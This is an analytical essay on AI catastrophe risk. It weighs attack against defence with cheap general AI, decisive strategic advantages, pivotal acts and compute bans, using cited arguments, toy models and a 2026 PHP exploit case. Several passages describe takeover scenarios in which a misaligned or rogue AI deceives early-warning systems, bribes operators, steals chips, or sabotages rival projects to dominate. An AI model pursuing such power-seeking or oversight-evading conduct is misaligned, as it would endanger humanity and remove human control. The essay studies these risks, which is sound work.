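Scholars of war use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1 and favours defence. The idea extends easily to other kinds of conflict, such as attacks on computers.

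The ratio of attack costs to defence costs doesn't show how much money each side has. If an attack costs a hundredth as much as defending against it, a group with $100,000 could force its target to spend $10 million, which any government can afford. One defence may also work against many attackers. For example, a software patch stops everyone who planned to use the flaw it fixes. In such cases, ten thousand attackers with the same plan cost the defender little more than one does, but defending against ten thousand different plans could be ruinous.

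The ratio also leaves out how much damage a successful attack does. A match costs almost nothing, while Americans spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on fire safety. Arsonists still do not bring down civilisation, because each fire burns in one place and the fire service can fight the next one even if it fails to stop this one. A contagious disease spreads by itself, so a single release may be enough to bring down civilisation.

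P3 therefore requires at least one kind of attack that a small group can afford, that defenders cannot reliably stop, and that is catastrophic if it works once. It does not depend on whether attack beats defence on average. One such kind of attack would make P3 true even if defenders had the advantage in every other field, while attackers could have the advantage in many fields that resemble fire without making it true.

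### Tyre's conditions

In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Tyre tries to say more exactly when a weak point of this kind exists. He starts from the advantage of attack over defence and adds a comparison between intelligence and material resources. He imagines two AIs, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150, each flying a fleet of drones, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent one needs to break even. If it needs only a few, the side with more factories wins, and at first that side is humanity. If it needs thousands, a side facing an even slightly smarter opponent has almost no hope of winning, whatever its material resources.

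The start-up cost of the weapon also matters, because governments have some chance of banning one that is expensive and conspicuous. Tyre therefore concludes that somebody must strike pre-emptively if people can cheaply or quietly develop an avenue of conflict that favours either attack or intelligence.

The condition about intelligence can favour defenders. A group that trains its AI on ten chips will often face companies and governments that run better systems on a hundred thousand. If small differences in intelligence decide conflicts, the companies and governments should win. The condition is alarming mainly when a misaligned system becomes more intelligent than all the others, or when the better systems are misaligned. P1 and P2 describe a world in which many actors have roughly equal AI, and in that world P3 depends mostly on attack being easier than defence.

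Tyre expects these conditions to hold because of what he calls adverse selection, in which the attacker chooses how to fight. If attack has the advantage in even one kind of conflict, a sensible attacker will use that one, and the defender's strength elsewhere is wasted. Anyone who hopes for safety therefore has to claim that defence is easier in every avenue an attacker might choose, including those nobody has thought of. If there were twenty avenues and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of favouring attack, the chance that at least one did would be about 64 per cent. Tyre also expects each generation of AI scientists to open up new weapons within months of the last, so a balance that favoured defence would not last long.

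Even if defence wins everywhere, the world might not be safe from a very intelligent system. The system could make money on the stock market or by selling better products, and attack only once it had more resources than its opponents. But that would take months or years, giving people time to notice.

In a footnote, Tyre reports a reader's objection that I find stronger than his reply. If attackers can always choose a winning front, Russia should have easily defeated Ukraine, since it could choose any avenue of attack. Weapons that strongly favour attack are rare in history, and with the possible exception of nuclear weapons, they have given an advantage in only one part of a war. Germany, for example, lost the war even though its submarines nearly cut off Allied shipping in the Atlantic.

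Tyre admits he is unsure what to make of this. He suggests that aggressors usually want to take things rather than destroy them, and notes that Russia could destroy Ukraine with nuclear weapons if that were its aim. He also suspects that we remember evenly matched conflicts because one-sided ones end too quickly to leave much of a record. The first answer has some force in the case of Aum, which wanted destruction, but less in the case of a misaligned AI that still depends on human power stations and chip factories and would lose by wrecking them. Either way, the objection lowers the odds in the calculation above. Each avenue has to be enough to destroy a civilisation on its own, not just favour the attacker, and the chance of that may be far below 5 per cent.

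### Why good AIs might fail to stop bad ones

A common reply to P3 is that good AIs will stop bad ones. In the 2022 discussion, Byrnes gave several reasons to doubt this, most of which concern people rather than AIs.

An AI can repair the computers of an army or a power grid only if the people in charge give it full access, and he expects them to hesitate for a long time before doing so. Designing a cure is also the easy part of stopping a pandemic. By his account, researchers designed a working Covid-19 vaccine in about a day, and the pandemic went on because of failures of coordination and government that extra intelligence would not obviously fix. There may also be defences that nobody would accept. If a rogue system could release microscopic self-replicating machines, the only protection might be to fill the environment with defensive ones first.

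Defence also has to work everywhere. Byrnes imagines a rogue AI in a New Zealand data centre that starts a nuclear war by deceiving early-warning systems, or by bribing or threatening their operators. An American AI with excellent judgement would be little help if the vulnerable radar station were in Siberia and the Russian army would not give the AI access.

In his best example, a company builds a trustworthy AI and asks it what to do next. The AI replies that it should improve itself, work out every way of destroying the world, and then find defences against them all. A company cautious enough to have built a trustworthy AI would be horrified and refuse. It would go back to publishing cancer research, and a few months later somebody else's AI would kill everyone. Effective action may also be illegal for defenders who obey the law, so that, as *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar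 world* puts it, the "good AI" may not be allowed to stop the "bad AI".

One participant in the discussion thought Byrnes was overestimating the attackers. The participant argued that much of the defence could be local and legal, because a country that watches for new pathogens and suspicious laboratory orders protects its own people whether or not Russia cooperates. Byrnes answered that an attacker would combine methods, using an epidemic to disorganise people, blackouts to stop the factories that make protective equipment, and captured drones to attack the survivors. The participant still saw few ways to reliably kill even a tenth of humanity, and argued that repeating a method brings diminishing returns, because survivors of one epidemic isolate themselves, and that armies would probably step in to guard the food supply.

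The reader's argument makes extinction look harder to bring about than pessimists suppose. It is less reassuring about Bostrom's lower threshold, the death of 15 per cent of humanity, because a bad enough epidemic could kill that many people without any drones. Byrnes's points about trust describe how institutions behave before a disaster. After a serious attack, a power company might hand over its passwords within a week. Whether that would be soon enough depends on whether people survive the first serious attack. Byrnes himself said he felt much less strongly about the need for a pivotal act than about the need to settle the question.

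### Ten thousand actors

With many actors, defence has to be almost perfect. Suppose 10,000 actors have general AI and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5 per cent in a year and 63 per cent in ten. To keep the ten-year risk near 1 per cent, each actor's yearly chance would have to fall to 1 in 10 million. With only ten actors, the original 1 in 100,000 would give a ten-year risk of about 0.1 per cent.

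The chance of a catastrophe depends on how often actors attempt one and how often defenders fail to stop them. If there are ten thousand actors and one in a thousand makes an attempt each year, there will be about a hundred attempts in a decade. If defenders stop 99 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds in that decade is 63 per cent. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, they would have to stop 99.99 per cent. No police force or public health service comes close to that, although an automatic defence, such as a patch on every machine, sometimes might.

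But groups that share a published method are not independent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the method is bad and gives each actor a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and a 90 per cent chance that it is harmless. Each actor's average risk is still 1 in 100,000, but the ten-year risk of catastrophe falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. After three years without a disaster, the chance that the method is bad would fall from 10 per cent to about half of one per cent. Three safe years would offer no such reassurance about malicious actors who act independently, because the risk from each new one does not depend on what earlier ones did.

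The risk would also change over time. If defenders learn quickly and every actor's chance of causing a catastrophe halves each year, the total risk over all future time is about 18 per cent. If the chance doubles each year because the systems become more capable, the risk reaches about 78 per cent within four years. The total therefore depends heavily on whether defences improve faster than attacks, which this arithmetic cannot determine. Even so, a risk small enough for any single developer to ignore can be intolerable when ten thousand developers take it.

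### What the historical record suggests

If technology were putting mass destruction within reach of small groups, the trend should be visible by now. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom's paper of almost the same name, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) says that people in technology often assert such a trend for guns, germs, planes and hacking, but that he has yet to see a data series that shows it for any of them. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher who compared weapons by an index of lethality. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon is about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47, and heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

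Nielsen offers the best evidence against P3, because it concerns small actors directly. In Nielsen's view, the great powers of 1900 could cause mayhem but not extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, at enormous expense, and by 2026 bioengineering may offer smaller actors "world-changing destruction" at much lower cost. But this is a judgement about what is possible, not the record of past events that Hanson asked for.

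The support teams may explain why there is no trend. A bomb programme needs hundreds of skilled people, any of whom can refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. General AI by definition can do nearly all of the intellectual work these people do. If the need for collaborators has kept small groups harmless so far, we can learn little from the historical record about a time when that need disappears. We could still learn something from it about materials and equipment, which general AI does not supply.

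Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme scenarios can justify more government, but we can imagine equally extreme scenarios in which more government causes the disaster, and nobody knows how to weigh the two against each other. He adds that governments have a poor record with such scenarios, citing policymakers' reaction to early fears about nanotechnology. This is an objection to acting on P3, however, and leaves open whether P3 is true.

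Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the share of the world's population that dies in war each year has varied widely but shown no long-run trend since about 1400, even though armies have gone from swords to tanks. He also argues that attackers have to defend themselves too, so any technology that makes attack easier endangers its inventor once others copy it.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, replies that war deaths do not measure the balance, because wars that favour defence can be long and bloody, as the First World War was. He sees a strong trend in territory, since four states now control about 30 per cent of the world's land and the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago surely held less than 1 per cent. More importantly, he argues that a long-run average does not protect the losers. Many societies were conquered or wiped out by neighbours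 whose advantage later disappeared, and a brief advantage might be all that an AI needs. An AI might also never need to defend itself. If it no longer depended on human labour, it could poison the air without much danger to itself.

O'Keefe finds a trend in the worst cases too. Before 1600 no war killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, and since then several have done so in every century. A reader suggested a less alarming explanation, that modern wars may involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed some 4.5 per cent of the country's people but a far smaller share of the world's, because only one country was fighting. O'Keefe agreed that this was a good point, and he had already noted that even the worst wars killed barely more than 1 per cent of humanity.

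In *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, Tabarrok later suggested a mechanism for the stability he saw. He considers $10,000 worth of drones that can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy will buy any defence that works and costs less than $10 billion, and the more there is to lose, the more kinds of defence become worth buying. This explains well why new weapons so often disappoint their inventors. But the mechanism works only if a defence exists at some price and there is time to install it before the loss.

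### When both sides spend more

Cheap AI lets both attackers and defenders do more, and it isn't obvious which side that favours. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied the question with simple models of invasions and cyberattacks. In both cases, growing investment by the two sides favours attack at first and defence later.

In their cyberattack model, a system has N flaws. The attacker and the defender each search at random, finding A and D flaws respectively, where A and D are their levels of effort. The defender fixes every flaw he finds. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker has, on average, A × (N − D) / N flaws that the defender has missed. The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws. The last column gives the effort that would be enough for an attacker who needs just one flaw unknown to the defender.

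| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Effort needed for one such flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |

When neither side searches much, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found half of the flaws, further searching leaves the attacker fewer to use. But if one flaw is enough for a disaster, the defender has to fix nearly all of them. With half of the flaws fixed, an attacker needs only a twenty-fifth of the defender's effort to find one that remains, and with 90 per cent fixed, still only a ninth. At 99 per cent, the attacker needs as much effort as the defender. Beyond that, companies that had already searched their own code would badly outmatch a small group with cheap AI.

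Garfinkel and Dafoe list the conditions that produce this pattern. Fully covering a point must be enough to hold it, and an attack that fails at every point must fail as a whole. The defender must eventually be able to cover every point, but until then there must be gaps the attacker can use. An army defending a border meets these conditions because enough troops can cover its whole length. Missile defence probably doesn't. If defenders fire one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting, an average of one missile gets through out of ten and a hundred get through out of a thousand. Growth on both sides therefore favours the attacker without limit, unless defenders can somehow fill the sky with interceptors.

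They leave attacks with pathogens and various forms of terrorism to later work. These cases matter most for P3, and it is hard to guess which pattern they follow. Nobody can prepare a separate vaccine for every possible virus, which resembles the missile case, but clean indoor air would protect against many viruses at once, which is more like guarding a border along its whole length.

### Software after the PHP emergency

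The model can be compared with a real case from October 2026. In 2024, researchers had found several flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, but nobody could exploit them, so nobody fixed them. According to the journalist Zack Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, a team at the firm Calif used AI to turn the flaws into working attacks. The team told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and months of secret work followed to get fixes to the largest hosting companies before the public release on 21 October.

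This mostly succeeded. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that details leaked the day before the release and that attackers had made their first attempts on 17 October. Many more attempts followed, but there was no initial wave of mass break-ins. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security field had overreacted. Whittaker thinks people were lucky, since the flaws were hard to exploit, and many servers remained unpatched weeks later.

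The episode supports the optimistic half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model in one respect. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, an engineer who had audited the same code in 2024 writes that three teams independently produced the attack within six weeks. When different searchers find the same flaws, an attacker is less likely to know of one that the defender has missed.

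It also undermines the model's weakest assumption, that defenders fix every flaw they find. Here they had found the flaws two years earlier and had not fixed them. After the release, the owners of millions of servers still had to install the patch. The PHP Foundation receives more and more bug reports but has about as many contributors as before. AI has made finding flaws much cheaper, and the slow part is now handling the reports, writing the patches and getting them installed.

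In a world of cheap general AI, defenders would first lose the months of secrecy. Secrecy was possible because the first people to find the attack were few and mostly friendly, and even so Amazon saw some skilled attackers at work before the release. If ten thousand groups could search as well as the best team of 2026, somebody hostile would find a flaw like this within days, and the largest hosting companies would not get their head start. But defenders could also use AI to search all of their code before releasing it and to install patches. People can usually recover from software failures, too. Losing most of the world's websites for a week would be extremely costly, but it would fall far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation unless power stations or weapons also failed.

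### Biology

P3 looks stronger in biology, where an attack can spread by itself and its targets are human bodies, which nobody can patch quickly. Whether it is strong enough depends partly on whether AI will soon be able to design viruses to order. Nielsen notes a "striking divergence" among experts. Some think the hype has run ahead of the science, while others are confident that the design of whole artificial cells is coming. Nielsen, who is not a biologist, takes the possibility seriously because progress is fast.

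The same disagreement extends to the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen reports that people with certain kinds of expertise find it very plausible that cheap recipes for mass death exist, and people without that expertise do not. The specialists may know something others don't, or they may have spent too long thinking about weapons. But scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, acted against their own interest. They publicly abandoned the work after concluding that immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria.

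Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that society will cope as it always has. On this view, governments can control DNA synthesis machines and screen orders for dangerous sequences, the police can watch for another group like Aum Shinrikyo, and AI will help with all of it. For every invention like asbestos or leaded petrol, there have been thousands whose early problems people solved. Nielsen expects this approach to keep working in the short term, but to fail if dangers begin to arrive faster than institutions can respond. Experts do not always foresee sudden advances. Admiral William Leahy, speaking as "an expert in explosives", told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

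Fire safety shows what such a response can achieve and what it requires. Cities became far harder to burn without anyone having to find and stop every arsonist. But people built those defences over generations, learning from fires that killed hundreds or thousands. For biology, P3 depends on whether the early disasters would be small enough to learn from and far enough apart to rebuild between them.

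## Whether anyone could gain a decisive advantage, and keep it

If the first disasters might be too large to learn from, somebody has to stop people from building dangerous systems. P5 is the claim that somebody could gain a decisive advantage soon enough and use it to enforce a ban. The first part of that claim is hard to judge, partly because writers mean different things by "decisive" and partly because cheap training, which makes such an advantage seem necessary, also makes it hard to keep.

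### Leads, riches and domination

The first company to train a general AI has a lead until someone else trains one, and it may or may not be able to do anything decisive in that time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the holder can also keep its position indefinitely. Byrnes's imagined AI that secures every data centre on Earth and then deletes itself meets the first definition but not the second, and it never becomes a singleton. P5 requires an advantage between these two, held long enough to put a lasting ban in place.

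Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage hard to gain. Patell and Guest point out that the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level. Russia has roughly 1,500 deployed strategic warheads, so a defence that stopped 99 per cent of them would still let about 15 through. For a 95 per cent chance that none got through, each warhead could have at most about a one in 30,000 chance of arriving. The holder would more likely try to find the submarines and mobile launchers beforehand, but it could not rehearse the operation.

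The political scientist James Fearon doubts that this would work. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he argues that nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. In the same essay, published in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he also argues that general AI could put weapons of mass destruction into many more hands. If he is right on both points, P3 gains support while P5 fails, which is the worst combination for anyone who accepts the other premises. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that people can judge whether such countermeasures would hold, and compare the attempt to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

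A leader might try to avoid the problem by quietly sabotaging rival AI projects without ever directly threatening a nuclear state, counting on the victim not to start a nuclear war over damaged computers. That takes much less power, but the victim keeps its weapons and can resist any later ban.

Domination could also come slowly, through wealth. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study by Sytsma (2026), models the gaps between two blocs in AI quality, AI use and hardware. These gaps tend to close as knowledge spreads. But better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Sytsma calls the advantage decisive when these effects keep widening the gaps until the follower can do nothing to restore the balance.

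Suppose hardware is plentiful, the quality gap would close by itself at a rate *a*, and the usage gap would close by itself at a rate *b*. Let *c* be how strongly wider use improves quality, and *d* how strongly better quality widens use. Both gaps shrink if *ab* is greater than *cd*, and grow if it is smaller. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, where AI progress stalls, *a* and *b* are 0.25 a year, *c* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.1, so *ab* is more than ten times *cd* and the follower catches up. In another, *a* and *b* are 0.2 but *c* and *d* are 0.9. If hardware never ran short, a 10 per cent lead in both quality and use would then grow more than twentyfold in five years, even though the AI is no more productive than a human worker and does not directly improve itself.

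Thousands of simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months produced both kinds of outcome. They also suggest that a follower who acts early has a much better chance than one who waits. But nobody has measured *c* or *d* for general AI, so Sytsma let them range from zero to one. The model also assumes that the leader keeps control of its systems. It shows that a modest lead could become permanent, but doesn't establish how likely that is.

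Even a huge economic advantage may not be enough for P5. The American economy is hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States did not prevent North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Sytsma's most extreme category is a hundredfold income gap within twenty years. If P1 comes true during those years, small groups will have general AI long before the leader is rich enough to police them all.

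### Free energy

Byrnes thinks a decisive advantage will be hard to avoid, whether or not anyone wants it. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* relies on "free energy", a term he takes from Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for opportunities to gain power that nobody has used yet. Examples are a profitable deal that nobody has made, a chip that nobody has hacked or secured, and a person whom nobody has either manipulated or taught to resist manipulation. A superintelligence may still find many such opportunities in a world where a human or a mediocre AI has nothing more to gain.

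Christiano suggests that well-behaved AIs could make the profitable trades and secure the vulnerable computers first. A misaligned AI that arrived later would then have few easy ways to grow. Nobody would need to rule the world to prevent a catastrophe, because no single system could suddenly outgrow the rest.

Byrnes replies that the opportunities will appear too fast. He expects his new kind of AI to go from nearly useless to the equivalent of a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann within two years. He compares the result to a pile of gunpowder the size of Mount Everest, which could conceivably burn gradually but will surely explode. He also doesn't think a period of mediocre general AI would help, because five years of it would use up only the opportunities that a mediocre AI can find and leave the others for whatever comes next.

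Byrnes argues that even if AI reached superintelligence in three or five steps, at least one step would be large enough for the newcomer to overpower everything before it. This is the weakest part of his argument. If superintelligence is a million times as capable as the first general AI, by some measure, five equal steps would each multiply capability by about 16, and twenty would each only double it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point with numbered levels. An AI at level 30 might dominate a world at level 15, though no AI dominates those one level below it. Byrnes considers such a gradual path implausible because he expects very little research to separate the first impressive system from superintelligence. Anyone who doubts this, as Greenblatt does, has less reason to expect one giant step.

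Byrnes also rejects the idea of preventing anyone from getting ahead by forcing developers to publish everything. He thinks this would speed up the final stage, and that no government could enforce it on a small group with a few chips. The first mover would have an advantage anyway, since an AI that steals some chips can use them to steal more.

Even an AI that used its power only to set up a long period of public deliberation, and then obeyed the result, would be a single point of failure, like the AI that deletes itself. If its makers had misjudged its aims, or if it had misjudged how to secure a power station, nobody could correct the mistake.

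### How far ahead a lead puts the leader

If training is cheap, this advantage lasts only as long as the leader can keep its methods secret. An employee can remember an idea and take it elsewhere, and even the highly secretive Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Trained systems can be stolen too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to reach only the second or third of five security levels, the fifth of which would keep out the most capable states.

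As long as the secret is kept, a head start gives a larger advantage the faster AI improves. If the leader and follower improve at the same exponential rate, the leader's capability is always 2^(L/T) times the follower's, where L is the length of the head start and T is the time capability takes to double.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a 3-month lead | Advantage from a 12-month lead |
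|---|---|---|
| Month | 8 times | 4,096 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 2 times |

The table simplifies by treating capability as a single number, and doubling capability doesn't necessarily double power. But it shows why people who agree about the length of the lead can disagree completely about how much of an advantage that lead gives.

Several things might keep AI out of the top row. A system that improves itself has to run experiments and train successors, which takes time on chips. If each training run takes three months, a leader who is six months ahead completes two more runs than the follower. If each run takes a couple of weeks, as Byrnes guesses, the leader completes about thirteen more. Improvements may also become harder to find. If that slows growth, a follower who stays six months behind still keeps getting closer in capability. Followers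 can also learn from the leader's products, so catching up may be easier than pushing ahead. On the other hand, an AI that invents better learning methods might find improvements faster than they become scarce.

Rivals can also combine. If their strengths simply add up, a leader four times as strong as each of six rivals can beat any one of them but not all six together. European states formed such coalitions against Louis XIV and Napoleon. Rivals of an AI project would have to notice the danger in time to form one, and the project might be growing quietly inside one building. The leader could also buy off some members with a share of its gains. A sixteenfold advantage would beat all six rivals together, and a 4,096-fold advantage would make alliances irrelevant.

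The leader must act before its nearest rival catches up, which could take only months. It must also have a ban in place before small groups can train general AI. With today's methods, that might be three to nine years after the first general AI, at the rates of progress discussed earlier. Breaking into a rival's computers might take days or weeks, but winning elections, cornering the market in chips or outgrowing the world economy takes years, so only the fastest methods are useful in a close race. Rivals will also be defending their computers with AI that is nearly as good as the leader's. If governments have prepared for misaligned AI by making all computers very hard to break into, even a well-meaning leader will find it hard to stop other projects.

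Any time the leader spends checking its own system also uses up its lead. If it is six months ahead and the act takes two, it has four months to find out whether the AI can be trusted with the task. Byrnes thinks a leader with excellent secrecy could use its lead to go slowly and test each step, but he expects this to provide months at best.

People who believe in a decisive advantage usually answer all these doubts with an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research enough to turn a short lead into a vast one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an explosion would also make the developers more likely to lose control of their AI, in which case no person or state would hold the advantage. This is a serious problem for P5, though it doesn't show that a decisive advantage is impossible. In the top row of the table, a leader could most easily overpower everyone, but its staff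 would also have the least time to understand what they had built.

### If striking first wins

Herd expected the first owner to attack to win, yet he thought a pivotal act would be difficult. A critic objected under *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that an attack that defeats everyone is already a pivotal act. The critic added that if nobody can stop others from building AI, the attacker has not really won, because somebody will build a new system and displace the attacker.

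Herd accepted that the same abilities serve both purposes. But he meant a good pivotal act, and he doubted that good people would carry one out before somebody worse attacked. A good person's first thought, he said, is not to tell an AI to hide and build a robot army. An AI that is only somewhat superhuman could not cleanly destroy all the world's chips. It would have to sabotage other projects through software and then watch everybody closely to prevent new ones. This might fail or lead to nuclear war. The critic would call an act feasible even if it had a 60 per cent chance of success and might kill millions, but while decent people hesitate over such an act, more owners get general AI and the act becomes bloodier.

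This removes the contradiction, but P5 requires only that some actor can gain the advantage, and on Herd's account that actor may well be one nobody would choose. After the discussion, Herd revised his forecast. He thought the first groups with general AI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even at great risk. He also thought a handful of systems under a few governments might coexist for a while, though not indefinitely.

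The critic's argument has a gap that Herd did not use. The critic assumes that whoever wins by attacking can then control what others build, but some attacks only destroy. Someone who releases a lethal virus might bring down civilisation without gaining any power to find out who is training AI in a basement. An attacker who breaks into every large computer network does gain some of that power. So an advantage for attackers in biology supports P3 but adds little support for P5, while an advantage in hacking supports both. Since P3 looks strongest in biology, it supports P5 less than the critic suggests.

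### Rivals who see it coming

In the cases so far, the leader chooses when to act, but its rivals may act first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race for superintelligence: that the winner gets a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about their own survival. If both are true, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their existence. If their spies can steal the results, the United States gains no lasting lead, and if not, China and Russia have a reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is finished.

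Katzke and Futerman see three ways for a leader to escape this. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the leader would then have no reason to race. The leader might hide the project, but they think this is unlikely to work because others can watch its electricity use, supply chains and researchers. Or the rivals might hold back because they expect to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety.

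The first of these answers counters the argument for an arms race but not the argument for a monopoly. A government that accepts P1 to P3 fears what thousands of small groups will do later, so it has a reason to seek the advantage even if no other government is seeking it. The second answer depends on the price of training. Katzke and Futerman assume that only a state with big data centres could build the first superintelligence. If ten chips are enough, as Byrnes expects, foreign governments have nothing obvious to watch or bomb. The danger of preventive attack is therefore greatest if general AI is expensive at first and becomes cheap later. In that case the leader would also have the most time to prepare its ban, if it were not attacked.

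*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises a proposed system of deterrence in which states would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, that neither could rely on its intelligence about the other's progress, and that there is no obvious point at which a state should attack. Rendall and colleagues add that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and that it is hard to imagine a state risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless.

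They also give reasons to expect an attack. States have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead, and the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and a crisis could break out there for other reasons. I think a surprise attack in peacetime is unlikely, but fear of the other side's AI could easily make both governments less willing to back down in a crisis that had already begun. An attack might not achieve much, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms to keep reducing the need for large data centres, so that destroying them would slow AI down without stopping it.

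A state that fears a rival's lead can also race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a second RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each decide whether to speed up at the expense of safety. When they think the prize for coming first outweighs the added risk, they tend to speed up, even if both would be better off holding back together. Cooperation becomes more stable when the risks look larger than the prize, though the countries may still race.

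Katzke and Futerman think the risks are large enough to change the game into what they call a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, because it still risks war and loss of control, and the state that held back gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. The numbers are only illustrations, and a government that valued sole possession at 12 would race whatever it expected the other to do. Governments act on what they believe the advantage is worth, so a strong belief in P5 gives them more reason to race, whether or not P5 is true.

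Patell and Guest ask whether the leader could reassure its rivals by promising not to use its power to destroy them. They describe two obstacles. The first is that the leader's circumstances will change. Breaking a promise might damage its trade and reputation, but those may matter little to a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Sacrifices made in advance to show good faith don't help much, because an aggressive state would gladly make them too if they kept its rivals quiet until it was ready. The second obstacle is that the leader itself may change. New people may come to power, or the same people may want more once they can have it.

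Such promises become more useful when rivals are uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 40 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40 per cent chance that America would get it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that America would then use it to destroy their state. The overall chance of America destroying their state this way is 8 per cent. A promise that halved the 50 per cent figure would lower the overall chance to 4 per cent, which might be enough to prevent a war. If the rivals expected to catch up eventually, the promise would need to hold only until then.

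A would-be monopolist cannot offer that last comfort, because it intends to stop anyone from catching up. It could promise to let other states keep their territory and governments, but not their freedom to build general AI. The strongest guarantee Patell and Guest consider is to build AI systems that cannot or will not help overpower another country. Nobody yet knows how to make such a guarantee reliable or how a rival could check it. If it worked, it might also prevent the leader from forcing an unwilling state to give up its AI projects, which is why the leader wanted the advantage.

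## What it would take to stop everyone else

Even if some actor gains a decisive advantage, it still has to keep everyone else from building general AI, which is harder the smaller a training run can be. If a run needs a giant data centre, the actor has to monitor a modest number of conspicuous buildings, but if ten chips are enough, it has to monitor every university department and many homes.

Anyone building general AI needs chips, a method and people able to use them, so a ban can act on the chips already sold, the production of new ones, knowledge of the method, or the people. The most detailed plans for a ban come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Its researchers want states to halt the development of superintelligence by treaty. A monopolist would have to find the same chips and people, with fewer willing helpers than a treaty organisation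 but probably a much better AI.

### Chips already sold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly governments could find the world's AI chips through sales records, inspections, satellite pictures and informers. The table compares this timetable with how long a cluster of each size, at the chip speed assumed earlier, would take to perform 2 × 10²² operations, Byrnes's guess for training general AI.

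| H100 chips (or equivalent) in one cluster | Searchers find all such clusters by | Time to train |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.4 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 14 hours |
| 100 | Day 100 | 6 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 36 days |
| 1 | Never | 19 months |

Someone who knew the method could finish training on a cluster of any size before the search was over, so the searchers have to do most of their work before the method spreads. The "never" in the last row is somewhat credible because it comes from people who want a ban to succeed.

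Power lines and waste heat make a large data centre easy to spot. But one H100 draws 700 watts, so ten of them would hardly stand out in an office block. Sales records help trace chips that people bought openly, but Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. That would be enough to supply 10,000 to 100,000 groups with ten chips each.

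Chip owners would bear most of the burden. Under the MIRI plan they could keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work, but anyone with more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to house them in a monitored building. Companies could tolerate this. If Byrnes is right about the single graphics card, gamers would have to do something similar. In that case, Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects control of computing power to fail altogether. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. But if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the historical rate they use, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one chip in about two and a half years.

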